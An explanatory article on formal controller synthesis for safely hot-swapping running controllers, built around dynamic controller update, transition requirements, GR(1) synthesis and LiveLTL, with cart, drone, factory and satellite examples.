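# Can formal controller synthesis guarantee safe online replacement of learned agent policies?

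## What does it mean to replace a running policy safely?

Replacing a running policy safely means changing it while the agent continues to act, without the agent breaking its rules before, during or after the change. A policy maps the agent's observations to its next action, and it may be a few lines of code or a neural network with millions of trained weights. The problem is older than learned policies. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) traces research on updating the code of running programs back to the 1970s. Developers of robots and software agents now face the same problem because they often retrain and replace learned policies, and some of their agents have to keep acting during the replacement.

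Most existing theory concerns controllers. A controller is a policy expressed as an explicit finite machine, with a set of states and, for each state, the actions that may come next. Because the machine is finite, an algorithm can check it exhaustively or construct it. A neural network has no such list of states, which makes guarantees for learned policies much harder to obtain.

The simplest way to replace a policy is to stop the agent, install the new version and start again. An, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update*, give financial transaction processing and transport control as fields where this interruption is unacceptable. Nahabedian (2020), in *Actualización dinámica de controladores de eventos discretos*, a doctoral thesis on updating controllers, describes an automated factory line. To change its controller offline, the operators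 let the line run empty, halt the plant, make the change and restart. One reason to avoid this is that a complete halt can do serious economic damage.

Other systems cannot be stopped harmlessly. Feiler and Li's *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes a laboratory rig in which two inverted pendulums, which topple unless a controller keeps balancing them, carry a rod on their tips. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) gives the example of a patrol drone whose operators learn that a person in a red jacket has gone missing nearby. They could fly the drone home, load a search program and send it out again, but they would much rather change its mission in flight.

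### The model and the rules

Proving that a replacement is safe requires a formal description of the agent's surroundings, called the environment model. Most work on controller updates uses a labelled transition system, which is a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, connected by arrows labelled with events. A run of the system is a path along the arrows.

In a simple example, a cart carries parcels from A to B through either a short corridor C or an outer route D. The cart is at one of these four places and is either loaded or empty, so the model has eight states. The cart can move between neighbouring places (A and B each border C and D) and pick up a parcel at A, and its machinery allows it to put a parcel down anywhere. The model therefore has sixteen moves, one pick-up and four put-downs, or twenty-one transitions in total.

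Events are either controlled, meaning the controller can bring them about or hold them back, or uncontrolled, meaning they happen or fail to happen regardless of the controller. For Zudaire and colleagues' drone, the command to fly to a cell of the map is controlled, and the arrival there is uncontrolled. In Nahabedian's factory, the command to polish a product is controlled, and the report of success or failure that follows is uncontrolled. The cart's controller determines every move, pick-up and put-down, and the only uncontrolled event is the hot swap, when a new controller takes over from the running one.

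Engineers write down what they require of the controller in temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The sign □ stands for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The variant in Zudaire's and Nahabedian's work builds its statements from fluents, facts that some events switch on and others switch off. For the cart, "loaded" goes on with a pick-up and off with a put-down. The rule that the cart puts parcels down only at B then becomes

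□(putDown → atB)

or, read aloud: at every moment, if the cart has just put down a parcel, the cart is at B. This is a safety rule, a requirement that something bad never happens. Zudaire and colleagues give the following formula for a delivery mission:

□(available → ◇deliver)

Whenever a parcel is available, the drone must eventually deliver it. This is a liveness requirement, meaning something good must eventually happen.

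Safety and liveness requirements differ in the evidence needed to show a violation. A finite record showing one parcel on the floor at D proves that the cart's safety rule was broken. No finite record can prove that the drone has broken the delivery requirement, because the delivery might still come. Only an infinite run without a delivery breaks it. Liveness requirements therefore set no deadline. A drone that delivers after a year satisfies the formula above, so an engineer who needs the parcel by noon has to add a separate safety rule that includes the deadline.

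### Synthesis as a game

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that meets a stated specification against every behaviour the environment model allows. The input consists of the environment model E, the specification φ and the set of controlled events. The output is a controller C, itself a transition system, that runs side by side with E and takes part in the events they share. In the formulation of Zudaire and colleagues, C has to satisfy three conditions:

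1. C and E together never reach a deadlock, a state in which no further event is possible.
2. C never blocks an uncontrolled event.
3. Every run of C and E together satisfies φ.

The third condition is the goal, and the other two rule out trivial ways of meeting it. Without them, a cart could obey every safety rule by staying at A forever, and a factory controller could do so by forbidding the report that polishing has failed.

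An and colleagues explain the problem with a metaphor from the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, in which the program and its environment are two players who take turns. The program wins if the requirements hold whatever the environment does, so a correct controller amounts to a winning strategy. The environment need not be hostile, but the controller has to cope with every sequence of events the model allows, however rare it is in practice.

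A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it under the environment model. In Nahabedian's factory, no controller can guarantee that polishing never fails, because failure is an uncontrolled event. It is reasonable to require that a faulty product leave the line only if it is marked defective, because the controller handles marking and unloading.

Realizability depends on the model as well as the rules. Suppose the cart must keep delivering parcels forever and must never be in C with a load. In the eight-state model, it can do both by taking the outer route. If we add an uncontrolled event that closes D for good, the same two rules become unrealizable.

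### A swap in the corridor

Suppose the cart is running under its old specification, which requires only that it put parcels down at B and nowhere else. Its controller repeatedly picks up a parcel at A, drives through C to B, puts the parcel down, and returns through C to A. The owners then add a rule that a loaded cart must never enter C. A new controller repeatedly picks up a parcel at A, drives through D to B, puts the parcel down, and returns empty through C to A. Each controller is correct for its own specification when it starts with an empty cart at A.

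The swap request arrives while the loaded cart is in C.

The exact form of the new rule matters at this point. A ban on the mere event of entering would have no bearing on a cart that is already inside. If the owners want loaded carts out of the corridor, perhaps because of a weak floor, they should write the ban over states:

□¬(loaded ∧ inC)

The cart is never both loaded and in C. If the new rules take effect at the moment of the hot swap, the cart breaks one of them before it moves, and no controller can prevent this.

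Even if the new rules are postponed, someone still has to choose the new controller's starting state, using a function of the old controller's state called the state mapping. The new controller's loop passes through six states, none of which represents a loaded cart in C. If the new controller begins in its usual starting state, its first command is to pick up a parcel, which is impossible in the corridor. If the mapping considers only the cart's location, it selects the loop's only state in C, which represents an empty cart on its way home. The cart then drives back to A with the parcel still aboard, and the system deadlocks because the controller commands a pick-up that a full cart cannot perform. An operator could make the cart match the controller by having it drop the parcel in the corridor, but that breaks the old rule, which the new specification keeps. Each controller has a proof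 of correctness, but neither proof covers a run that begins under one controller and continues under the other.

An and colleagues give an example from ordinary software in which the fault is harder to see. A client obtains a security token from an authentication component and uses it to call a server, which asks the same component to verify the token. Version 2 of the component has stronger encryption and cannot verify tokens from version 1. If the swap happens after a token is issued but before it is verified, the server waits for a check that no component can perform. Both versions are correct, and each has only one internal state, so only one state mapping is possible, and it is unsafe. Whether the swap works depends on the token the client holds, which is part of the environment's state. An and colleagues therefore object to methods based only on translating the old program's state into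 the new program's. They compare the new program to a substitute player, who doesn't need the first player's strategy but must be able to finish the game from the position on the board.

Sometimes the failure is silent. In a trip-booking example from Sokolowski and colleagues, a workflow books a hotel and then tries to book a car. Between the two steps, the hotel component changes to a version with a different booking number format. When the car booking fails and the workflow tries to cancel the hotel, it may find no booking or cancel somebody else's.

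### When is it safe to change a running system?

Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues ask this question in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* and begin with the conservative answer that components can be replaced safely when they are not taking part in any interaction. Kramer and Magee made that answer precise in 1990 with the notion of quiescence, which Wermelinger (1997) describes in *A Hierarchic Architecture Model for Dynamic Reconfiguration*. A component is passive when it has no unfinished transactions of its own and will start no new ones, though it still serves requests from others. It is quiescent when it is passive and has no requests left to serve. To make a component quiescent, a manager sends a "passivate" message to it and to every component whose transactions could lead to a request on it, waits for all of them to confirm, and then makes the change.

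This condition is disruptive. In Wermelinger's example, a server has one manager, two agents and two clients in front of it, and replacing the server requires all six components to become passive. Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) judged the condition stricter than necessary and proposed a weaker one in *Tranquility*. Roughly, a component is tranquil when it is idle and no component that has already used it will use it again within the same transaction. Tranquility is easier to reach, but Sokolowski and colleagues point out that it is safe only if components behave as black boxes, meaning that one component is unaffected by which version another has used. The token example violates this assumption. After the client has finished with the authentication component and before the server calls it, the component is tranquil, but swapping it then makes the transaction fail.

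Quiescence remains in use. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024), on patching databases as they run, treats the quiescence of program threads as the prerequisite for a patch. However, quiescence may be slow to arrive. *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, by Hayden, Saur and colleagues, reports the concern that an update may wait too long, or even forever, if it needs every thread to block at a set point. According to Wermelinger, Kramer and Magee's model rules this out by assuming that every transaction finishes in bounded time and that the system never deadlocks.

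Early work on synthesis made a similar assumption. In *Synthesizing Dynamically Updating Controllers from Changes in Scenario-based Specifications*, Ghezzi, Greenyer and Panzica La Manna (2012) construct a controller that switches to the new behaviour as soon as possible. According to Nahabedian, this method assumes that the old controller regularly returns to its initial state, where the change is safe. In *Formalizing correctness criteria of dynamic updates derived from specification changes*, La Manna, Greenyer and colleagues (2013) define when an update counts as correct after the specification changes. An and colleagues add a monitor that tracks recent events and permits the swap only when the environment is in a suitable state. In the token example, this means the swap cannot happen between a token's issue and its verification. Nahabedian and colleagues object that all this work requires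 the system to reach a safe state unaided, which they call a very strong assumption.

The operator of the cart can simply wait for the old controller's next move, which takes the cart to B, where it puts the parcel down, and then install the new controller without trouble. Waiting may not work in Nahabedian's factory, where the owners replace the polishing tool with a painting tool and require that no polished product be on the line when the new rules begin. Raw products keep coming in and the old controller keeps polishing them, so the line may never be free of polished products. Somebody has to stop the polishing of new products while the finished ones clear the line. Zhang and Cheng recognised in 2005 that a system may need to be steered in this way, but they left it to the user to devise the strategy. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2018) describes a technique that synthesises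 the strategy as part of the new controller, which first takes over under the old rules and then brings the system to a state in which the rules can change.

### The parts of a complete guarantee

A complete claim that a replacement is safe specifies which rules hold, in which model, from which starting states, and during which period. If any of these is missing, readers will struggle to assess the claim and may overrate it.

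People have to supply the rules, including those for the changeover. The factory's engineers might require that the line be free of polished products first, or they might prefer to change at once and let half-finished products leave marked as defective. Each of these is a transition requirement, a rule on what may happen between dropping the old specification and adopting the new one. Nahabedian leaves the choice to experts in the field because it has no general answer. In an emergency, they may want hardly any restrictions, so that nothing delays the update.

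The proof covers only what the model describes. The model may change during the update, as when the painting tool replaces the polishing tool, and then the guarantee has to hold across both models and the switch between them. The proof does not cover events that appear in neither model, such as a jammed wheel, which is not among the cart's twenty-one arrows.

The request to replace a policy may arrive when the agent is in any state. Zudaire and colleagues stress this for a delivery drone that keeps flying while its operators write the new requirements, so nobody can know in advance where it will be at the hot swap or what it will be carrying. They synthesise one controller that works from any state the old mission can reach. It contains one plan for a swap on a leg with one package aboard and a different plan for a swap on another leg with two.

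The transition period needs the most care because the rules do not all hold at the same time. In Nahabedian's definition, the old rules hold until the controller signals their end, and the new rules hold from a separate signal onwards. The two sets may overlap, or there may be a gap in which only the transition requirement applies. The definition also requires both signals to eventually occur after the hot swap. Otherwise, a controller that kept the old rules for ever and never adopted the new ones would count as a safe update.

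A complete guarantee for the cart would hold in the eight-state model from any of the six states the old controller can be in when the request arrives. The cart would put parcels down only at B throughout, and it would always reach a point after the hot swap from which it is never in C with a load.

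## How does controller synthesis compute a safe replacement?

Controller synthesis computes a safe replacement by combining the old rules, the new rules and the rules for the transition between them into a single specification. An algorithm then builds a controller that satisfies this specification from any state the old controller may be in. Nahabedian and colleagues posed this as the dynamic controller update problem in 2016. The journal version, *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers*, restated it for labelled transition systems and added the proofs, and Nahabedian's thesis contains the fullest account.

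### The inputs

An update starts from a running controller C that satisfies the old rules G in an environment model E. The engineers supply a new environment model E′, new rules G′, and the transition requirement Θ. In the factory, E describes how the polishing tool responds to commands, and E′ describes the painting tool. Both the old and new rules are safety rules of the form □G, where G is a combination of fluents that has to be true at every moment.

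The last input is g, a mapping between environment states. When the surroundings change from E to E′, g gives the state of E′ that corresponds to the current state of E. The cart's surroundings stay the same, so its g maps every state to itself.

Choosing g can be harder when the old controller's state doesn't determine the new one. Nahabedian discusses the RailCab, a driverless rail vehicle that receives signals as it passes certain points on its way to a crossing. The track's owners install an extra sensor between two of these points, and the new rules require the vehicle to check the crossing's barrier after passing the sensor. The old controller doesn't monitor this sensor, so if the update comes while the vehicle is between the two points, the controller's state doesn't show whether the vehicle has already passed it. The old model has one state for this stretch of track and the new model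 has two, so Nahabedian uses a g that maps the one state to both. The new controller then has to be correct in either case. If the sensor's signal arrives, the vehicle checks the barrier, and if the signal for the next point arrives first, it crosses under the old rules.

The mapping g may also leave states out. When Zudaire and colleagues extend their delivery drone's map, g covers only the cells that the old and new grids share. The drone can therefore switch to the new map only in one of those cells, and the new controller has to fly it there.

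### The events

Four special events mark the stages of an update.

| Event | What triggers it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| hotSwap | The surrounding software, at any moment | The new controller takes over from the running one |
| reconfig | The new controller | The environment passes from E to E′, as when the factory installs the driver for its painting tool |
| stopOld | The new controller | The old rules cease to apply |
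| startNew | The new controller | The new rules apply from here on |

Synthesis treats hotSwap as uncontrolled, so the new controller can neither cause nor delay it. The other three events are controlled. Two of them, stopOld and startNew, have no physical effect, and a cart standing still at B can issue both. They only mark points in a run that engineers can refer to in formulas.

The whole system consists of two sequences running side by side:

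(C ⟨hotSwap, f⟩ C′) ‖ (E ⟨reconfig, g⟩ E′)

On the left, the old controller C runs until hotSwap, and then the new controller C′ continues from the state that f assigns. Synthesis has to find both C′ and f, the state mapping from the previous section. On the right, the surroundings behave as E until reconfig and as E′ afterwards.

### The conditions

An update is correct if every run of this system satisfies four formulas.

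1. **G W stopOld.** The old rules hold until the new controller signals stopOld. The sign W stands for "weak until", which means that if stopOld never comes, the old rules hold forever.
2. **Θ.** The transition requirement holds throughout.
3. **□(startNew → □G′).** From the moment of startNew, the new rules hold forever.
4. **□(hotSwap → (◇stopOld ∧ ◇reconfig ∧ ◇startNew)).** After the hot swap, the other three events all eventually occur.

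In addition, the system must never deadlock, neither controller may block an uncontrolled event, and f must cover every state of C.

Safety rules alone do not ensure that the update happens, so the synthesis also requires eventual progress. Nahabedian also synthesised a factory controller without this requirement. After taking over, that controller could go on accepting raw products, drilling and polishing them, and sending them out under the old rules forever, without breaking a safety rule or completing the update. According to *Live Synthesis* (2021), which presents a related method, Nahabedian and colleagues add to the approach of Ghezzi and colleagues a proof that the system reaches the update state.

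The conditions do not fix the order of stopOld and startNew, so they allow a gap between the old rules and the new ones. Zudaire and colleagues use a default transition requirement that rules it out:

□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

By default, at every moment either the old rules are still in force or the new ones already are. Nahabedian's version allows a gap between the two but forbids any other event during it, which has much the same effect.

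Without a transition requirement, the cart could behave badly during the update without breaking any rule. If it were in the corridor with a parcel aboard, the new controller could signal stopOld, drop the parcel on the floor, and then signal startNew. The old rule would have ended by the time the parcel landed, and the new rules would begin just afterwards with an empty cart. The default requirement excludes this, but it can also leave an update with no solution when the old and new rules contradict each other.

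### Taking over at once and changing the rules later

The new controller always takes over immediately, but it may have to follow the old rules until the new ones can take effect.

Zudaire and colleagues' drone example shows both cases. The drone is carrying packages 1 and 3 to location C, where the old mission requires it to deliver them and collect package 2. The new mission gives the packages different destinations. If the hot swap happens on the way to C, the new controller can signal startNew and stopOld immediately. When the drone arrives, it keeps packages 1 and 3, because C is no longer their destination, and picks up package 2.

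Now suppose the new mission also forbids the drone from carrying all three packages together. If the drone adopted the new rules before reaching C, it could neither drop the two packages there nor collect the third. The synthesised controller takes over just as early but postpones the change of rules. It flies to C, delivers packages 1 and 3 and collects package 2 under the old mission. It then switches to the new mission and flies to B instead of A, where the old mission would have sent it.

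### Why the state mapping covers every state

Zudaire and colleagues' drone keeps flying while the synthesis runs, so f must assign a starting state to every state of the old controller. If the synthesis finishes before the drone reaches C, the drone is carrying packages 1 and 3 at the hot swap. If the synthesis takes longer, the drone has already delivered both under the old mission and is on its way to A with package 2.

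Other work relies on assumptions that avoid the difficulty. According to Nahabedian, one method for Petri nets, another kind of formal system model, assumes that the running system is frozen during the computation. Much of the research on reconfiguring controllers assumes that engineers know all future configurations at design time and compute the changes in advance.

Mapping each old state to the new state it most resembles can be dangerous. In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues apply the method to the medication procedure of a cancer ward. A new regulation forbids doctors to prescribe while new test results are waiting to be examined. The old procedure kept no record of arriving results, so a patient halfway through it seems to match the new state in which no results are waiting. If the hospital maps the patient to that state, a doctor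 may prescribe without seeing results that have arrived. It is safer to map the patient to a state in which results may be waiting. Working out such a mapping by hand is hard for a large procedure, so Nahabedian and colleagues have the engineers state the transition requirement and let the synthesis algorithm compute the mapping.

### Turning an update into an ordinary synthesis problem

Ordinary synthesis takes one environment model and one specification as input. Nahabedian expresses the update in this form by building a single large environment model with three phases.

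In the first phase, the old controller and E run together. The construction renames every event that the old controller controls, so that the new controller can observe these events but not control them. The second phase begins with hotSwap, after which the new controller is in charge and the environment behaves as E. The third phase begins with reconfig, after which the environment behaves as E′, starting from a state that g allows. A five-state machine runs alongside and permits stopOld and startNew only once each, and only after hotSwap.

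The specification is the conjunction of the four formulas, with each fluent changed to respond to both the old and new event names, because the first phase uses renamed events. Otherwise, a parcel picked up before the swap would not count as loaded.

The hot swap is possible in every state of the first phase, and the controller cannot block it, so any solution must include a continuation from each of those states. The first part of the solution behaves exactly like the old controller, so each state of the old controller has a matching state there. To build the state mapping, the algorithm follows the hotSwap arrow from each matching state and records the state it reaches as the new controller's starting state. It then deletes the first part, which the new controller never needs. Otherwise, every new controller would contain a copy of its predecessor, and the copies would accumulate with each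 replacement.

### Computing the winning states backwards

The synthesis algorithm works backwards from the outcomes to find the winning states, from which the controller can satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

For safety rules, controller synthesis starts from the states in which a rule is already broken. It adds every state from which the environment can force the run into this set, and repeats until there are none left to add. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the set after i rounds as the states from which the environment can force a violation within i steps. The states outside the final unsafe set form the safe set, from which the controller can keep the rules forever. At every turn, the controller chooses an event that keeps the run in the safe set. Such an event always exists, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the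 state to the unsafe set.

To make something happen, the algorithm computes an attractor. *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) defines the attractor of a target as the set of states from which a player can force the game into the target. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) builds it in layers. Layer R₀ is the target itself, and each later layer follows from the one before:

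Rⱼ₊₁ = Rⱼ ∪ {own states with some move into Rⱼ} ∪ {opponent's states with every move into Rⱼ}

In a control problem, a state may have both controlled and uncontrolled events. It joins the set if all its uncontrolled events lead into the set and at least one event of either kind does. The layers also give the controller its strategy, which is to move from each layer to a lower one. Starting from layer n, it reaches the target in at most n steps. The computation takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph.

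### Solving the cart

The cart's old rule concerns where it puts parcels down, and the new rules add the ban on being in C with a load. The transition requirement is the default. The model of the surroundings does not change, so reconfig has no effect, but the progress condition still requires reconfig to occur.

The combined model has seventy states. Six represent the old controller's delivery loop in the first phase. The other sixty-four come after the hot swap, because each of the eight cart states can occur before or after reconfig, and with neither, one or both of the signals stopOld and startNew.

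Twenty of these states break a rule. In sixteen of them, the old rules have ended and the new ones have not begun, which the default requirement forbids. In the other four, the new rules are in force while the loaded cart is in C. From each of the remaining fifty states, some permitted event leads to another of the fifty, so all of them are safe. The algorithm then computes the attractor within this set. The target consists of the seven states in which all three events have occurred.

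| Events still needed | States | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | The update is complete |
| 1 | 14 | Only stopOld or only reconfig is missing |
| 2 | 14 | stopOld is missing, together with startNew or reconfig, and the cart is not loaded in C |
| 3 | 8 | All three events are missing and the cart is not loaded in C (seven states), or the loaded cart is in C and only reconfig has occurred (one state) |
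| 4 | 1 | All three events are missing and the loaded cart is in C |

These forty-four states and the six from before the hot swap make up the fifty, so the update is realizable.

Immediately after the hot swap, none of the three events has occurred. In seven of the cart's eight states (at A, B or D, loaded or empty, or in C without a load), the new controller signals startNew at once, followed by stopOld and reconfig, so the new rules begin before the cart moves. If the cart is in C with a load, it has to make one move first. The new controller keeps to the old rules, drives the cart to B, and signals startNew there. The cart then puts its parcel down at B, which both sets of rules allow, and returns empty through C.

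The rules also allow the cart to go back to A. The synthesis tool that Nahabedian and colleagues use generally takes the shortest route to its goals, but A and B are each one move away, so the two routes to startNew are equally short. B is the better choice because the parcel belongs there, and an engineer can ensure the cart goes to B by adding a transition requirement that forbids turning back.

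The resulting controller has only twenty-two states. Six are possible starting states, one for each state of the old controller. Ten cover the stages between the signals, and the last six form the new delivery loop. The state mapping sends the old controller's "loaded in C" to a starting state whose only command is to drive to B. The new controller in the previous section deadlocked because it had no such state.

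The cart controls all its own moves, so the example does not show the effect of an uncooperative environment. Suppose instead that the outer route D may close for good at any moment when the cart is not on it. A loaded cart at A is then no longer in the safe set of the new rules. If D closes, the cart may not enter C with its parcel or put the parcel down at A, and it has nowhere else to go, so it deadlocks. A loaded cart in C must therefore go on to B, because it could not safely adopt the new rules at A. A loaded cart at A should head for D, and if D closes first, it has to go through C to B while the old rules still apply. The update can still be completed from every state, but the cart can never again collect a parcel under the new rules, because that would leave it loaded at A.

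### Requirements that recur forever

The cart's rules so far would let it drive around empty forever, so the owners also require that deliveries continue, written □◇putDown, which means that the cart puts down a parcel again and again without end. Synthesis with requirements of this kind can take a great deal of computation. For arbitrary formulas in the temporal logic that Nahabedian uses, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. A general algorithm has to translate the formula into an automaton that records everything about the past that may still matter, and this automaton can be very large.

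Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, avoid this by restricting the formulas to a class called GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1:

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

The formula requires each goal g to be true infinitely often if each assumption a about the environment is true infinitely often. To satisfy it, a controller can pursue the goals in turn and start over after the last one. The controller only has to remember which goal is next, and the synthesis algorithm can work directly on the states of the model.

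The algorithm has three nested loops. The outer loop starts with all states as candidates for the winning set and removes those that fail. The middle loop computes an attractor for each goal, which is the set of states from which the controller can reach the goal and still be in a candidate state afterwards. The inner loop adds states in which the controller may wait, possibly forever, because some assumption about the environment remains false. According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), a winning controller moves into states where it waits for the environment, states closer to the current goal, or winning states that satisfy the goal.

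This takes polynomial time because each loop either only adds states or only removes them, so with N states it can change its set at most N times. Three nested loops give a bound proportional to N³. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) explains that starting a loop from its previous result instead of from scratch reduces this to N². Bloem and colleagues state the same bound, counting each operation on a whole set of states as one step.

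Under the new rules, the middle loop finds that a loaded cart can deliver in one event from B, two from D and three from A. An empty cart needs four events from A, five from C or D, and six from B. Each delivery leaves the cart empty at B, from where it can deliver again, so the outer loop removes nothing and deliveries can continue forever. If D is closed for good, the middle loop finds that the cart can deliver only when it is loaded at B. That delivery leaves it empty at B and unable to deliver again, so the outer loop removes the loaded state at B too. No state is left, so the requirement is unrealizable.

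Zudaire and colleagues use GR(1) to extend dynamic controller update to missions with recurring goals. They turn the progress condition into a recurring goal with fluents that switch on when an event occurs and never switch off. For the cart, the liveness part of the specification becomes

□◇HotSwap → (□◇(OldStopped ∧ NewStarted ∧ Reconfigured) ∧ □◇putDown)

Because these fluents stay true once they become true, requiring them to hold infinitely often is the same as requiring them to become true at some point. The formula is in GR(1) form, so the whole update problem can still be solved in polynomial time. Their version drops the old mission's liveness requirements at the hot swap unless the transition requirement preserves them.

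The computation takes even less time when all the rules and the transition requirement are safety rules, as in Nahabedian's original problem. For deterministic models, in which the same event never leads from one state to two different states, the time is proportional to the size of the combined model.

### What the proof covers

Nahabedian proves that the algorithm is sound and complete. Soundness means that any controller and state mapping it returns solve the dynamic controller update problem. In a solution, the four conditions hold in every run of the combined system, there is no deadlock, and the controllers never block an uncontrolled event. Completeness means that if the algorithm returns nothing, no solution exists.

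The proof of soundness is by contradiction. If some run of the real system broke one of the conditions, renaming the old controller's events before the hot swap would turn that run into a run of the three-phase model that breaks the same condition. But the synthesised controller meets every condition in that model, so no such run exists. For completeness, Nahabedian takes an arbitrary solution of the update problem and places the old controller in front of it, joined by the hot swap. The result solves the ordinary synthesis problem, so whenever an update is possible, there is a solution for the algorithm to find.

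Because the synthesis is complete, a negative answer is useful: it shows that the problem has no solution as specified. Nahabedian distinguishes three causes. The new rules may be impossible to keep in the new environment, in which case the engineers have to correct them. The transition requirement may be impossible to satisfy, for example if the cart's owners insist on the new rules from the instant of the hot swap. Or the system may have no guaranteed way to reach a point where the change can happen. For example, if the factory's engineers require an empty line before the new rules begin, there is no solution, because the controller does not control when raw products arrive and the line may never be empty. In the last two cases, the engineers can weaken the transition requirement and run the synthesis again.

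The guarantee depends on several premises, and the most important is that E and E′ are correct, which Nahabedian makes the engineers' responsibility. The controller must also observe every uncontrolled event. Synthesis is possible without full observation or with nondeterministic models, but the computation required may grow exponentially in either case.

The theorem treats both changes as instantaneous. In Zudaire and colleagues' drone, the update manager reads the old controller's state, installs the new controller and sets its starting state in a single uninterruptible operation. If the drone dropped a package after the old state was read but before the new one was set, f would supply an outdated starting state. Nahabedian likewise treats reconfig as a single event, although installing new hardware or software may take many steps. Where that assumption is unrealistic, engineers can model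 the separate steps as part of E′.

Like any liveness requirement, the progress condition sets no deadline. For the cart, the layers show that the update takes at most four events. However, the model has no clock, so they don't show how long the drive from C to B takes.

The old controller must also be an explicit finite machine that satisfies its own specification, because the first phase of the construction contains a copy of it and the state mapping refers to its states. This requirement matters less for some systems. All eight of the cart's states are winning after the hot swap, so a new controller that can observe the cart's position and load could take over regardless of the predecessor's internal workings.

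## What happens to unfinished tasks and contradictory rules?

A synthesised update meets its specification, but the specification may be flawed. It may leave out a task that the old controller had started, so the new one isn't required to finish it. It may also require the agent to obey the old and new rules at the same time, which is impossible if they contradict each other.

### Tasks that nobody finishes

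Suppose the cart's owners turn it into a night patrol. Its old specification contained the liveness requirement

□(pickUp → ◇putDown)

which means that the cart eventually puts down whatever it picks up. The new specification requires the cart to visit A and B again and again, and it keeps the rule that parcels go down only at B. If the hot swap happens while the cart is at D with a parcel, the new controller can signal startNew, stopOld and reconfig at once and then patrol forever with the parcel aboard. This update satisfies all four conditions for correctness, and the customer never receives the parcel.

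The original method accepted only safety rules, so it had no such tasks to lose. Zudaire and colleagues had to deal with them when they added liveness requirements for drones. One option was to treat a liveness requirement like a safety rule and keep it in force until stopOld:

(available → ◇deliver) W stopOld

This formula applies at every moment before stopOld. If a parcel becomes available just before that signal, the drone still has to deliver it, even if it does so long afterward. The formula doesn't require the drone to deliver parcels that become available after stopOld.

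Zudaire and colleagues decided against making this the general rule, because the drone could then never abandon a pending delivery. Operators sometimes need it to, for example when a person goes missing and the search should probably not wait for the parcels. They instead split the old mission into a safety part and a liveness part and apply the first condition only to the safety part, so all the old liveness duties end at the hot swap. Engineers who want the drone to finish its deliveries can add the formula above to the transition requirement. The same formula with pickUp and putDown would make the patrolling cart eventually leave its parcel at B.

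The formula does not count parcels, so if three become available before the swap, a single delivery afterwards satisfies it for all three. To require all three deliveries, engineers have to give each parcel its own events.

### Passing open tasks on to the new system

*Live Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, takes the opposite default, in which the new system inherits whatever the old one left unfinished. The paper's example is a satellite orbiting Mars. Base stations on the ground send it measurements and wait for an instruction after each one. Once all stations have sent measurements, the satellite must also send a report to Earth. If one station breaks down, the satellite waits for its data forever and the reports stop, so the engineers need to replace the satellite's controller. They cannot just remove the broken station from the specification, synthesise a new controller and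 start it from scratch, because another station may still be waiting for an instruction and the new controller would have no record of that.

Finkbeiner and colleagues express the correct handover in LiveLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic (LTL). A LiveLTL specification consists of an old formula φ and a new formula ψ. The old system produces a finite first part of the run, η, and the new system produces the infinite remainder. The new formula applies from the first step after the swap, as if the run had started there. The old formula applies to the whole run, except that its "always" requirements end at the swap. The new system must still meet any "eventually" requirements that the old system left unfinished.

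To make this exact, φ is first rewritten so that "not" stands only in front of basic facts. Its temporal operators are then "next", "until", which includes ◇ as a special case, and "release", written R, which includes □. In "a R b", b has to hold up to and including the moment when a becomes true, or forever if a never does. LiveLTL treats every release formula as satisfied from the swap onwards. The formula □(request → ◇grant) therefore still requires a grant for each request made before the swap, but not for later ones.

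Because every "always" ends at the swap, the new system inherits only duties that it can complete in finite time, not standing prohibitions. For example, if the old specification banned a drone from flying over the town after picking up a dangerous load, that ban would end at the swap even if the load were still aboard. To keep the ban, engineers have to repeat it in ψ and word it to cover loads picked up before the swap.

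The definition also depends on how engineers write the old formula, and Finkbeiner and colleagues leave it to them to avoid ambiguous wording. Take a drone that lowers parcels on a cable and must hover until the cable is back in. One way to write this is

hover U cableIn

where U stands for "until". A logically equivalent version is

◇cableIn ∧ (cableIn R (hover ∨ cableIn))

which requires the cable to come in eventually and the drone not to stop hovering before then. Suppose the swap happens while the cable is out. Under the first formula, the new controller has to keep hovering until the cable is in. Under the second, the hovering requirement is a release formula and ends at the swap. The new controller then only has to bring the cable in at some point, and it may fly off with the cable hanging down.

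### Keeping track of what is still open

The new system's duties depend on what happened before the swap. Suppose the satellite serves stations 0 and 1, and its last three steps were as follows.

1. Station 1 sends a measurement, and the satellite sends instructions to both stations and a report to Earth.
2. The satellite sends an instruction to station 1.
3. Both stations send measurements.

If the swap happens now, the new controller still has to send an instruction to each station and a report to Earth. If only station 0 had sent a measurement in the last step, the only unfinished task would be sending the instruction to station 0.

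The record of a long-running system would grow without limit. Finkbeiner and colleagues replace it with an obligation monitor, a finite machine that runs beside the old system and tracks only the part of the old formula that events have not yet settled. For a satellite with a single station, the monitor has four states. In its starting state, no obligation is open. A measurement moves the monitor to a state where the satellite must send an instruction at some later step. The monitor returns to its starting state only when the satellite sends an instruction in a step with no new measurement. The monitor never grows while the system runs, but its number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

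With this information, engineers can synthesise a finite-trace update, which has to be correct only after the run that actually took place. A universal update has to be correct after every run the old system could have produced. Operators can install it at any moment without knowing the history, but the new system always starts in the same state and must fulfil every duty the old one might have left unfinished. For example, the satellite's new controller would send an instruction to every station, whether or not that station was waiting for one. The specification allows this because it only forbids the satellite from sending instructions forever to a station that has stopped sending measurements.

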